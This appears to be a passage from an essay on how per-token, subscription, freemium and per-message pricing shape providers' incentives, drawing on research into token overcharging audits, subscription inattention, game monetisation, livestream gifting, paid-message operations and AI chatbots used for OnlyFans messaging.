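One comparison counts against the prediction that token billing lengthens reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A company with a closed model controls the sale of its tokens, so it should have more to gain from long reasoning. But it also bears the cost of every token that a flat-rate subscriber uses, and such companies often serve the same model to subscribers and to customers who pay by the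 token, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of token billing.

### One word, two bills

A provider can also charge for tokens that the model never produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider sees both tokens, but the user sees only the word and a bill. The model's vocabulary also contains the tokens "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", which spell the same word. If the provider reports those instead, the user pays for four tokens rather than two.

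The provider's profit on a reply is

$$r \cdot n_{\text{reported}} - c \cdot n_{\text{generated}} - k,$$

where $r$ is the price per token, $c$ is the cost of generating one, and $k$ is the cost of working out a false report. Reporting more tokens does not change the cost of generating the reply, so if $k$ is small, each extra token is almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen the motive. A dishonest newcomer could advertise a price 20 percent below an honest rival's, report 25 percent more tokens, and earn the same on each reply while attracting more customers.

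Such a provider would have less freedom if it had to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many services restrict the model to the most likely candidates at each step, for example those that together account for 95 percent of the probability. A token outside that group would give the user grounds to dispute the bill. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But they also used a simple shortcut to find profitable splits that passed. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, it raised the bill by up to 11.2 percent when the candidates covered 99 percent of the probability, 1.8 percent at 95 percent, and 0.28 percent at 90 percent. The tests used a high randomness setting, as is common in creative writing.

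Disclosure would therefore remove most of the profit at the stricter settings. Without disclosure, a user can still count the tokens in a visible reply with the provider's published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Velasco and colleagues note that a provider could publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

### Paying by the character

"Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens. If users paid by the character, reporting more tokens would earn the provider nothing extra. Velasco and colleagues also proved that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only those based on characters remove the incentive to misreport. If two splits of the same word had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Every split must therefore cost the same, including the split into single characters, so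 the price of a token must equal the total price of its characters.

A provider could switch from charging by the token to charging by the character without changing its average profit margin. It would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averaged four characters, $50 per million tokens would become $12.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" would cost as much as two tokens did before. Profit on individual replies would vary, because computing costs would still depend on tokens. With the small Llama model and an initial margin of 20 percent, 92.4 percent of replies remained profitable. The replies that lost money had few characters per token, as replies in languages other than English often do, so charging by the character might give providers a reason to neglect those languages.

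Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that paying by the character would not stop a provider from making its model wordier. It would also do little about hidden reasoning, since users cannot count characters they never see.

### Checking the count

Auditors could check token counts on users' behalf. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test in which an auditor sends a provider one prompt after another and keeps a running score, $M$, that starts at 1. After each reply, the auditor updates it:

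$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \lambda E).$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens reported minus the average number the model would use for the same text, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the auditor gives to each reply. For an honest provider, $E$ averages zero, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which limits the chance of a false accusation to 5 percent. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and exactly one surplus token in every reply, the score would pass 20 after 32 replies. In experiments, the test caught dishonest reporting within about 70 replies. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. These are available for open-weight models, while a proprietary provider would have to agree, or be required, to share them.

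Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. Sun and colleagues designed a system in which the provider supplies a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token, and an auditor checks samples to see whether the tokens exist and relate to the answer. The system detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts, but only 40.1 percent when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that dishonest providers could evade three recent audits because the audits relied on evidence that the provider could manipulate. Against Sun and colleagues' system, providers could inflate counts by an average of 1,469 percent without detection.

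### Padding the answer

If a provider makes the model write more and reports the length accurately, an audit of the token count will find nothing wrong. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested five ways of lengthening replies on four open-weight models. Each made the average reply more than 10.2 times its normal length on every model, and charges for output would rise by the same factor. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average, from 77.9 percent.

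The multiples are so large partly because the normal replies could be very short. The largest increase was 720-fold, and the researchers cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, so the normal reply from that model must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A reply ten times that long is only a few sentences, and would be much easier to overlook than a 600-token answer that grew to 6,000 tokens. The more aggressive methods were also easier to notice. A judging model rated 97 percent of replies as natural under two of the methods, but only 25 percent under the one that lengthened replies most.

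The audit in the same study works without the provider's help. It sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request to set out the reasoning first. The request normally makes a reply much longer, but it adds little length if the provider is already padding its replies. With 20 questions, the audit detected padding 85.1 percent of the time on average, with false alarms below 2 percent. With 50 questions, detection rose to 94.4 percent.

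### What real sellers have billed

Chen and colleagues also ran the audit on 15 live third-party services that offered OpenAI's GPT models. It flagged seven, which the researchers do not consider proof of deliberate padding. The result also calls for caution because six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold, and the researchers had measured false alarms only on open-weight models. The audit flagged none of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini but seven of the other eleven, possibly because newer GPT models that already explain their reasoning respond weakly to a request for more. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because services advertising the same model sometimes got different results.

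*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the actual charges at ten gateways. These services resell access to several companies' models through one account. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published rates implied. One of the others charged 7.6 percent more, and the other charged 62.8 percent more, billing $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81. OpenAI's own service, used for comparison, billed the correct amount.

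Another gateway in Lin and colleagues' data billed at its published rates but reported 365,000 output tokens, while OpenAI reported 201,000 for the same questions. Padding could explain the difference, as could a different model sold under the same name. They found signs of substitution at several gateways. At one, only 13 percent of the replies sold as GPT-5 matched that model's profile, compared with 97 percent from OpenAI.

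These studies show that providers have the opportunity and a motive to overcharge. Their closest evidence of actual overcharging involves resellers, and the cause of the excess bills is unknown. None found a model's developer misreporting tokens or padding replies. A large developer has a reputation to protect, but Velasco and colleagues doubt that this is enough to prevent overcharging, citing the car industry's falsified emissions data. They add that many smaller providers have less reputation to lose.

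### The price of a finished task

Business customers can protect themselves by comparing what it costs to complete a task, because list prices can be misleading. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and three other institutions, compared every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. The figure was 32 percent in a revised version with 12 sets of tasks.

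Hidden reasoning was the main reason that models with lower prices per token sometimes cost more to use. On one mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 hidden tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both gave the right answer, but Gemini's cost 2.5 times as much despite its much lower price per token. When Chen and colleagues left hidden reasoning out of the costs, 70 percent of these reversals disappeared. These results don't show that Google lengthened the reasoning to raise its revenue, since a smaller model may need more steps.

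List prices can mislead. If customers choose by price per token, a seller can attract them with a low price and recover the money by billing for more tokens, but if they choose by cost per finished task, unnecessary reasoning makes the seller less competitive. Some services also let customers set how much reasoning effort a model uses, as *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes, so they can adjust their costs without changing supplier. To compare costs reliably, they need to test many requests, because the same model can use up to 9.7 times as many hidden tokens on one attempt at a question as on another.

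Competition also reduces the price of each token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drove the price premium for reasoning models down from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters. Cheaper tokens make padding less profitable, but also harder to notice on the bill.

Metering also gives users a reason to ration their use. At 2 cents a message, forty late-night messages to a chatbot cost 80 cents, and a user who sees the total rising has a reason to stop that a subscriber lacks. The same charge may discourage someone from asking a useful follow-up question about a medicine. When an employer buys tokens for its staff, they have no bill to worry about, so any restraint has to come from a limit the employer sets.

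## Evidence from older subscriptions and freemium games

Subscribers have no running total to watch, and many also lose track of whether they use the service at all. DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years (*Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, 2006). Staff swiped each member's card, so the clubs had an unusually accurate record of visits. At two of the clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

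The 866 members who paid at least $70 a month went to the gym an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them $17.27. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying $10 per visit instead. Among the earliest to join, monthly members overpaid by an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they spent over their whole membership.

These members had probably expected to go more often. When DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall, the gym-goers among them predicted 9.5 visits for the following month, more than twice as many as the clubs' members made. Members also let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, which would cost someone paying $80 a month about $185.

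The renewal rule mattered as well as the flat fee. Monthly memberships renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while annual memberships expired unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year. This was not an experiment, because members chose their own contracts. However, annual members went to the gym more often in the early months, so they should have been more likely to stay. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

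### Subscribers who stop paying attention

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment records to observe inattention. When a bank card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to give the seller the new card's details, so a normally automatic renewal becomes a decision. If subscribers were already making that decision every month, a new card would have little effect on cancellations.

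Einav and colleagues studied about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, newspapers and security, using data from a large American card network from August 2017 to December 2021. Around a card replacement, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully on the new card, so most cardholders had not abandoned the account, although some might have moved the subscription to another card.

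To estimate the effect on revenue, Einav and colleagues assumed that subscribers cancel when the service is no longer worth its price, but only in months when they are attentive. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, the chance of being attentive in a given month averaged 18 percent across the services. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87 percent compared with full attention. The increase ranged from 14 percent at one service to 230 percent at another, where full attention would have shortened the average subscription from 14.2 months to 3.9.

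A second model, in which people notice but put off cancelling, fitted about as well for half the services and implied a revenue gain of 120 percent. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more than procrastination, though their data cannot separate the two. Both models take the initial subscribers as given, so they leave out people who foresee their own forgetfulness and never sign up. Accounting for these people would reduce the seller's gain. In the inattention model, requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue.

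A company that charges a flat fee can therefore benefit when subscribers forget about the service rather than use it more. This gives the company a reason not to remind absent subscribers that they are still paying, and to make the cancel button hard to find. The incentive affects billing pages more than the chatbot's replies, because absent subscribers don't use the chatbot.

Inattention also changes a company's incentives toward subscribers who do use the product. If most subscribers renew without deciding to, this month's conversations have little effect on this month's renewals, so the company gains less from making users dependent or from giving them good answers. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. The card records end before ChatGPT's release. Going to a gym also takes far more effort than typing a question, so fewer chatbot subscribers may overestimate how much they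 will use the service.

### How free games sell

A free game earns money from ads and from the minority of players who buy things while they play, not from fees that people forget they are paying. Its designers therefore have to create moments when paying seems worthwhile. Petrovskaya and Zendle, in *Predatory monetisation?*, asked 1,104 players to describe transactions they had found misleading, aggressive or unfair, and sorted the answers into 35 techniques.

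A timer makes players wait or pay to keep playing. A puzzle game might give the player five lives, restore one every half hour, and sell a full set for a dollar. The wait begins just after a defeat, when the player most wants another try. Players who don't pay have a reason to come back later in the day, so the timer can make playing a habit for them.

Daily rewards give players a bonus for opening the game. Research reviewed in *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) found that players often compare collecting these rewards to work but still try to do it regularly. A battle pass combines the same idea with a purchase. The player pays for the pass and then has to keep playing to unlock its items.

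In-app currency makes prices harder to follow. Suppose an outfit costs 600 gems and the shop sells gems only in packs of 500 for $5. The player has to spend $10 on an outfit that seems to cost $6, and the 400 gems left over are a reason to buy another pack.

A loot box is a paid random prize. If a box costs $2 and one in a hundred contains the character a player wants, getting that character costs $200 on average. But 37 percent of players who spend $200 will still not have it, and they can try again for another $2. Players can open boxes in quick succession, and gambling researchers consider how quickly players can try again to be one of the strongest predictors of addictive behaviour.

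### Who pays for everyone else

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Monetisation*, analysed $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. In some games, everyone who paid spent roughly the same amount. In the group of games where spending was most concentrated, 1 percent of paying players provided about 38 percent of the revenue, so on average they spent about 60 times as much as other paying players. In the most extreme game, the top 1 percent spent an average of $66,285. Games that relied more on their top 1 percent also tended to get more money from each of those players, and simulated casinos ranked highest.

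The industry calls these players whales, a term borrowed from gambling. They could be wealthy people with an expensive hobby or people who have lost control of their spending, and transaction records cannot show which. Meschik and colleagues investigated this using a survey of 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the previous year. The top tenth of these 818 accounted for 61.4 percent of the spending.

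| | Other paying pupils (733) | Heavy spenders (85) |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending in a year | about €73 | about €1,005 |
| Family affluence score, out of 13 | 9.71 | 9.58 |
| Probable gaming disorder | 4.2% | 14.1% |

The heavy spenders' families were no better off than the others', which suggests that wealth alone doesn't explain heavy spending. Heavy spenders were over three times as likely to have a probable gaming disorder, meaning they reported serious trouble controlling their play. Higher scores on the gaming disorder test were still associated with heavy spending after Meschik and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and family affluence.

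But 73 of the 85 heavy spenders did not reach the threshold for gaming disorder. Pupils with a probable gaming disorder accounted for 10.3 percent of all spending, and those with a probable gambling disorder for 14.7 percent. At least three-quarters of the money therefore came from pupils with neither.

The survey may not tell us much about adults, because an adult who spends thousands on a game may be in a very different financial position from a 15-year-old with prepaid cards. The affluence score is based on things like cars and holidays, so it measures the parents' means. The pupils also reported their own spending from memory.

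### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Researchers usually test the link between loot boxes and problem gambling with a questionnaire that scores how severe a person's gambling problems are. They often report the link's strength as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in one measure that goes with differences in another. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 players and found an η² of 0.054 between problem gambling and spending on loot boxes, compared with 0.004 for other in-game purchases. On average, people without a gambling problem spent between $1 and $10 on loot boxes, and problem gamblers spent between $20 and $40. Zendle and Cairns compare the link in strength to the one between problem gambling and alcohol dependence.

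People with strong feelings about loot boxes might have been more likely to answer that survey. To address this, Zendle and Cairns surveyed 1,172 players who did not know what the study was about (*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, 2019). The result was almost the same, with an η² of 0.051. The link was stronger among older adolescents, with an η² of 0.120 (Zendle, Meyer and Over, *Adolescents and loot boxes*, 2019). Adolescents who had bought loot boxes in the previous month scored more than twice as high on problem gambling as those who had not.

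The link between loot boxes and problem gambling has at least three possible explanations. Loot boxes might cause gambling problems, people with gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes because they resemble gambling, or problem gamblers might overspend on everything in games. Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game*, tested the third explanation when Heroes of the Storm stopped selling loot boxes. Among 112 players, the problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards. If they had been overspending on everything, they should have bought other items instead. The finding is fragile, though, because it lost statistical significance in one analysis after a correction for multiple tests.

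Studies that follow people over time can show which behaviour comes first. In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) followed 126 Canadians aged 19 to 25 for six months, 83 of whom did not gamble at the start. According to a summary in *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026), loot-box spending predicted who later took up gambling and how much they spent. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (2025) reviewed five studies of adolescents, all of which found that early exposure to in-game purchases or gambling ads predicted later gambling problems. Of four comparable studies of adults, two found that gaming led to gambling and two did not.

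This evidence makes it more plausible that loot boxes cause some gambling, especially among the young, but it does not rule out a third factor, such as impulsiveness, that leads people to buy loot boxes first and bet later. The surveys suggest that sellers earn more from people with gambling problems, whether or not loot boxes cause those problems.

Whether someone buys loot boxes is also a poor measure of harm. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (2022), buyers scored 2.20 for problem gambling and non-buyers 1.07, but their wellbeing scores were almost identical, at 46.09 and 45.81. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1* (2023) measured risky engagement with loot boxes, rather than spending, among 1,495 buyers and found that riskier engagement was associated with lower wellbeing and more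 distress.

### What regulators have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced settlements with Epic Games in December 2022. Epic makes Fortnite, a free-to-play game that sells costumes and dance moves. The company agreed to pay $520 million, including a $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy. The other $245 million was for refunds over dark patterns, which are designs that steer users to act against their own interests.

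The FTC alleged that Fortnite players could be charged for pressing a single button while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could buy the game's currency without a parent's consent. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges, and it used internal tests to make the cancel and refund features harder to find.

The order bars Epic from charging players through dark patterns or without their clear consent, and from locking accounts over disputed charges. By June 2025, the FTC had sent players nearly $200 million in refunds.

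In January 2025, the FTC brought a case over loot boxes against the maker of Genshin Impact, which trades as HoYoverse. The FTC alleged that players had to buy virtual currency and exchange it several times, at awkward rates, before they could open a box. It alleged that this hid how much they were spending, and that some children spent hundreds or thousands of dollars. It also accused the company of misleading players about the odds of winning the rarest prizes.

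HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million. Under the proposed order, it would have to get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16, publish the odds and exchange rates, and let players buy boxes directly with real money. No court ruled on the allegations, many of which HoYoverse called "inaccurate", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Genshin Impact maker fined $20m over 'deceptive' loot boxes*. Two FTC commissioners dissented from three of the five counts.

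Belgium's regulator classified paid loot boxes as gambling. Meschik and colleagues cite research showing that more than 80 percent of the highest-grossing apps in Belgium still offered them. They note that some games have dropped paid loot boxes but kept other dark patterns, so banning one dark pattern may just lead companies to rely on others.

In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban selling under-18s loot boxes or items that give paying players an advantage. Games would also have to state a real-money price for their virtual currency. Petrov (2026) explains in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text, and that it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. The proposal also targets subscription traps and would let users turn off addictive features, according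 to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that a separate reform could bring fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global turnover.

Britain is still relying on the games industry to regulate itself. On December 4, 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) announced a four-point plan for better age checks, risk awareness, information and reporting. An earlier survey of nearly 2,500 children for the department found that 45 percent had spent money on loot boxes. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow.

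### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot's message cap resembles a game's timer because the user must either wait or pay to continue. A cap that interrupts an intimate conversation has the same commercial advantage as a timer that starts after a defeat, because in both cases the user badly wants to continue. A limit that resets after five hours also gives the user a reason to return the same day.

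Daily rewards would be easy for chatbots to copy, and the reward may not need to be gems. A chatbot acting as a friend could bring a user back just as well with a message such as "How did the job interview go?" Such messages would also be harder to regulate than login bonuses, since many users would welcome them. In-app currency needs no adaptation, and some companion apps already use it, along with random draws.

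Assistants have a less obvious counterpart to the loot box. A user who dislikes an image and spends another credit to try again is paying for an uncertain prize. But a game company makes a prize valuable by making it rare, whereas an image generator that keeps producing images users dislike is likely to lose customers.

The analogy with mobile games fails on costs, because another round of a game costs the company almost nothing. A game's timer is therefore there to sell something or bring the player back, whereas a chatbot company may cap messages simply to control its computing costs. The details of a cap can help to show whether it is meant to control costs or sell upgrades. A cap meant to control costs should be tighter for long chats and expensive models, as Google's limits are for long chats, and the price of lifting it should be related to the cost of the extra messages. A cap meant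 to sell upgrades would come when users least want to stop, whatever the conversation had cost.

Heavy users also contribute to profit differently in games and conversational AI. A player who buys a $100 costume provides almost $100 of profit, and the company can let thousands of others play free in the hope of finding one such buyer. ChatGPT's most expensive plan costs about 60 times as much as its Go plan, roughly the gap between the biggest spenders and other players in the games where spending is most concentrated, but its subscribers can use far more computing power in return. Big spenders are therefore more likely to matter to companion apps that sell virtual gifts or avatar outfits, which cost little to supply, than to assistants that charge a flat fee.

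This difference will shrink as computing becomes cheaper. A companion app that runs on a small model can already afford to offer more free conversation than one that runs on a large model, and if its messages cost almost nothing, computing costs can't easily justify a cap.

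## Evidence from tips, gifts and paid messages between people

Live streamers broadcast to viewers who can choose whether to tip, and chat operators write to strangers who pay for each reply they send. Both jobs consist largely of giving people attention, as a companion chatbot does, so they give a rough idea of what behaviour the same payments might encourage in chatbots.

### What makes viewers pay

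On Twitch, one of the largest live-streaming sites, watching and chatting are free. Viewers can buy a virtual currency called Bits, at about 100 to the dollar, and send some to the streamer with a message. They can also buy subscriptions for other viewers, usually people Twitch picks from the chat. Everyone in the chat then sees who paid and how many subscriptions that person has given on the channel.

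Chinese platforms publicize givers even more. In *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (2018), a survey of 527 Chinese users, 66 percent had sent streamers paid gifts. Each gift appears on every viewer's screen, a leaderboard ranks the top givers, and everyone is notified when a top giver joins. Most givers gave because they liked the content or wanted to support the streamer, and one used gifts as a special way of saying hello. The 66 percent is probably too high for viewers in general, because the researchers paid people to answer and nearly a third of respondents were regular streamers.

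On Twitch, giving is much rarer. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,068 streams from two weeks in September 2022 and counted one giver of subscriptions for every 77 people who chatted. These givers seem to like recognition. They gave only 2.4 percent of their gifts anonymously, compared with about 20 percent on the fundraising site GoFundMe.

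Twitch's semi-random choice of recipients also let Kim and colleagues test whether receiving a gift makes people more likely to give one. Recipients' odds of later buying a gift for someone else were 2.7 times those of comparable viewers who had received nothing. If 1 in 100 of those viewers went on to give, between 2 and 3 in 100 recipients would. The effect was stronger when the recipient was the only person to benefit, and it disappeared when the giver was anonymous. People may therefore pay partly because they feel they owe something to a person they can identify.

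Rivalry between donors has mixed effects. Streamers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, compete in contests that viewers help them win by sending gifts. *Motivations and Expectations for Virtual Gift-Giving in Douyin Live Streams* (2021), based on interviews with 12 women who had sent gifts to male hosts, found that some also gave to help a host meet a target set by the platform. One interviewee would not give if a host had already received enough. Kim and colleagues found that gifts from very frequent givers made recipients less likely to give, and they cite Chinese evidence that viewers send fewer and cheaper gifts when others are sending expensive ones. A leaderboard may therefore encourage the few people near the top and discourage everyone else.

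Viewers also pay to get a response. *Live Multi-Streaming and Donation Recommendations via Coupled Donation-Response Tensor Factorization* (2021) compared two popular Twitch streamers. One was playing a game, received bursts of donations after impressive moves, and thanked the donors all at once. The other was just chatting, and viewers tended to donate when she was free to answer. However, *Audience and Streamer Participation at Scale on Twitch* (2020) found that donations and subscriptions did not typically lead to longer exchanges.

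### Which performances earn more

Cheerful streamers generally earn more. *The impact of streamer emotions on viewer gifting behavior* found that happiness and surprise increased gifts, but that sadness could too. *The Impact of Emotional Diversity on Tipping in Live Streaming* (Chen, Ji and Lin, 2023) found that streamers who showed a wider range of emotions received more in tips, especially if they were experienced. A streamer who acted on these results would be lively most of the time and occasionally show sadness.

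Longer broadcasts also tend to earn more, up to a point. UIC, a Chinese university, reports in *On JAMS! Cracking code of live streaming secret*, a summary of its own research, that five-hour sessions were the most likely to attract the most tips and other paid interaction, and that engagement could fall in sessions of six hours or more.

Most of this research compares broadcasts, so it shows which performances earn more but not whether the money changed anyone's behaviour. The payment could also cause the performance, since a streamer who has just received $100 has a good reason to look happy. Many streamers carry on without such payments. *PopFactor* (2018) found that nearly 45 percent of Twitch streamers had not received a single paid "cheer", worth one cent, a year after opening their accounts.

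### Loneliness and one-sided bonds

Viewers may feel that they know a streamer, even when the streamer has thousands of viewers and cannot know them all. *Gift-giving intentions in pan-entertainment live streaming* calls this kind of one-sided relationship parasocial and argues that it increases attachment and loyalty. The paper measures the intention to give, which is weaker evidence than a record of payments. The Douyin interviews had similar findings. Some viewers regarded hosts as friends, and others used the streams mainly to meet fellow fans.

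There is even less evidence on loneliness. Some of the Chinese users interviewed for *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* said they watched because they felt lonely and wanted company. Their answers do not show that lonelier viewers spend more, or that spending affects how lonely they feel.

### A dollar for every reply

Texting Factory charged men to exchange messages with women who did not exist. A reporter who worked there undercover described the job in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (2023). Operators around the world wrote as the same invented women, using a shared file on each customer's job, marriage and hobbies. A customer paid more than $1 for each message he sent, and an operator earned about 6 cents for each message they wrote. An operator who wrote 300 messages in a day would earn about $18, and customers would spend more than $300 if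 they answered every message.

The company earned money only when the customer wrote back, so it designed the work to get replies. Operators had to end every message with a question. The company scored them on how well they got men to respond, and told them to keep each customer's "interest, curiosity and hope alive" so that he would buy more credits. If he asked to meet, they made an excuse that left the possibility open. If he stopped writing, they sent "trigger" messages to bring him back.

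This case fits well with the earlier prediction that per-message fees encourage follow-up questions and unresolved conversations, but not with the prediction that they encourage short messages. Texting Factory required at least 75 characters and recommended more than 150, because the extra typing cost the company nothing and a longer message was presumably more likely to get a reply.

One customer had been talking to the same character for three years, and another had spent more than $1,000. An operator told the reporters that most customers were lonely, and that some lived in retirement homes where their families no longer visited. This is one worker's impression, though she had read a great many of their messages.

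Texting Factory shows what a company can do with a per-message fee, but the fee did not force it to deceive people. An advice service could charge the same fee and tell customers when they didn't need to write again. Services that don't charge per message can also end their messages with questions. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One former user of Replika, which sells subscriptions, recalled that her companion always had something else to ask.

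### Hired writers on OnlyFans

On OnlyFans, fans pay a monthly fee to follow a creator, often a performer in pornography, and can then buy individual messages, photos and videos. The company keeps 20 percent. Fans spent $7.2 billion on the site in the year to November 2024 (Ball 2025, *OnlyFans FY 2024*). *Breaking Down OnlyFans’ Stunning Economics*, an earlier analysis by Ball, puts one-off purchases at more than 60 percent of spending. Screenshots posted by the creator Bhad Bhabie attribute over half of her revenue to paid messages, but nobody has independently verified them.

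The subscription is therefore partly an entrance fee, and much of the money comes from conversations with subscribers. Some creators reserve direct messages for their most expensive tier, and fans who pay for it can make requests that lead to further charges. But creators with thousands of paying fans can't write to them all, so many hire agencies whose staff, known as chatters, write in the creator's name.

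For *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, Peachey (2024) obtained a 77-page manual in which one agency instructed chatters to make the fan feel he could trust them more than anyone else, and to keep him hoping for a real girlfriend. Such a manual guides a chatter much as a system prompt guides a chatbot.

Two former subscribers from Illinois sued OnlyFans, alleging that they had paid to talk to creators but had talked to agency staff instead (404 Media, *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*). In a similar case, *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a federal court in California ruled largely against the fans in May 2026. The legal blog post *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) explains why. The site's invitation to "direct message with this user" was not part of its contract with fans. The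 fraud claim against OnlyFans failed because the company had disclosed that third parties might be involved. The false-advertising claims against the agencies failed because the fans had not identified the specific statements that misled them.

The court did allow a privacy claim against the agencies to proceed. The fans alleged that the agencies had given chatters access to the fans' names, photos and viewing requests, which may have broken a law on disclosing video-viewing records. The deception itself went largely unpunished, so the agencies' main legal risk came from sharing the information that made it convincing.

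### Admirers who sold upgrades

Dating services have used attention from strangers to sell subscriptions. JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites, let people create profiles for free. New users soon received messages from people who appeared to live nearby, but they could not reply without a paid plan costing $10 to $30 a month. The FTC alleged in 2014 that nearly all the messages came from fake profiles that the company had created. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small icon, a "v" inside a "C", for "Virtual Cupid". The complaint also alleged that JDI renewed subscriptions without proper consent. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop using undisclosed virtual profiles.

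Free users of Match.com could not reply to messages, and the company emailed them when somebody showed interest ("You caught his eye"). In a 2019 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that millions of these contacts came from accounts created by outsiders that Match had already flagged as probable frauds. Match allegedly kept emails from suspect accounts away from subscribers but still used them to advertise to nonsubscribers.

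Match measured the link between fraudulent messages and sales. It counted 499,691 subscriptions bought between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of an email about a fraudulent message. Some of these people would have subscribed anyway, so the figure is an upper limit on how many the messages persuaded within that time.

In March 2022, a court dismissed the claims about these emails. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains that Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for content that other people provide, and that the court considered the scammers' messages to be the harmful content. Match settled the rest of the case for $14 million in August 2025 (Morris, 2025, *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC*). The terms the FTC lists concern misleading guarantees, locked accounts and cancellation.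 Chen and Hiniker link this settlement to "fake love" notices, but the court had already dismissed those claims.

A company that makes a companion app would probably find it harder to use Match's defence. If the app's character sends a free user an affectionate message that only subscribers can answer, the company's own software wrote the message, so the case looks more like JDI's. The company would have one advantage over JDI if the user already knew the character was artificial.

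### Software already in these jobs

AI has been writing some OnlyFans creators' messages since at least 2024. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024) described FlirtFlow, a chatbot built by an agency that managed about 70 creators. According to the agency's chief executive, Luc Jaris, perhaps half of them used it, as did dozens of creators at other agencies. OnlyFans bans chatbots from writing messages, but Jaris said that FlirtFlow could send them without detection. A rival product, Botly, drafted replies for a person to send, and its maker reported more than 100,000 chats a month.

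FlirtFlow started with small talk about the fan's home, boss or dog. Jaris said the chatbot couldn't ask for a tip straight away because it first needed information to form a connection. At the time, he thought it was most useful for accounts too busy for even 14 human chatters, and that people were still better at some sexual specialities. Language models have improved a lot since then.

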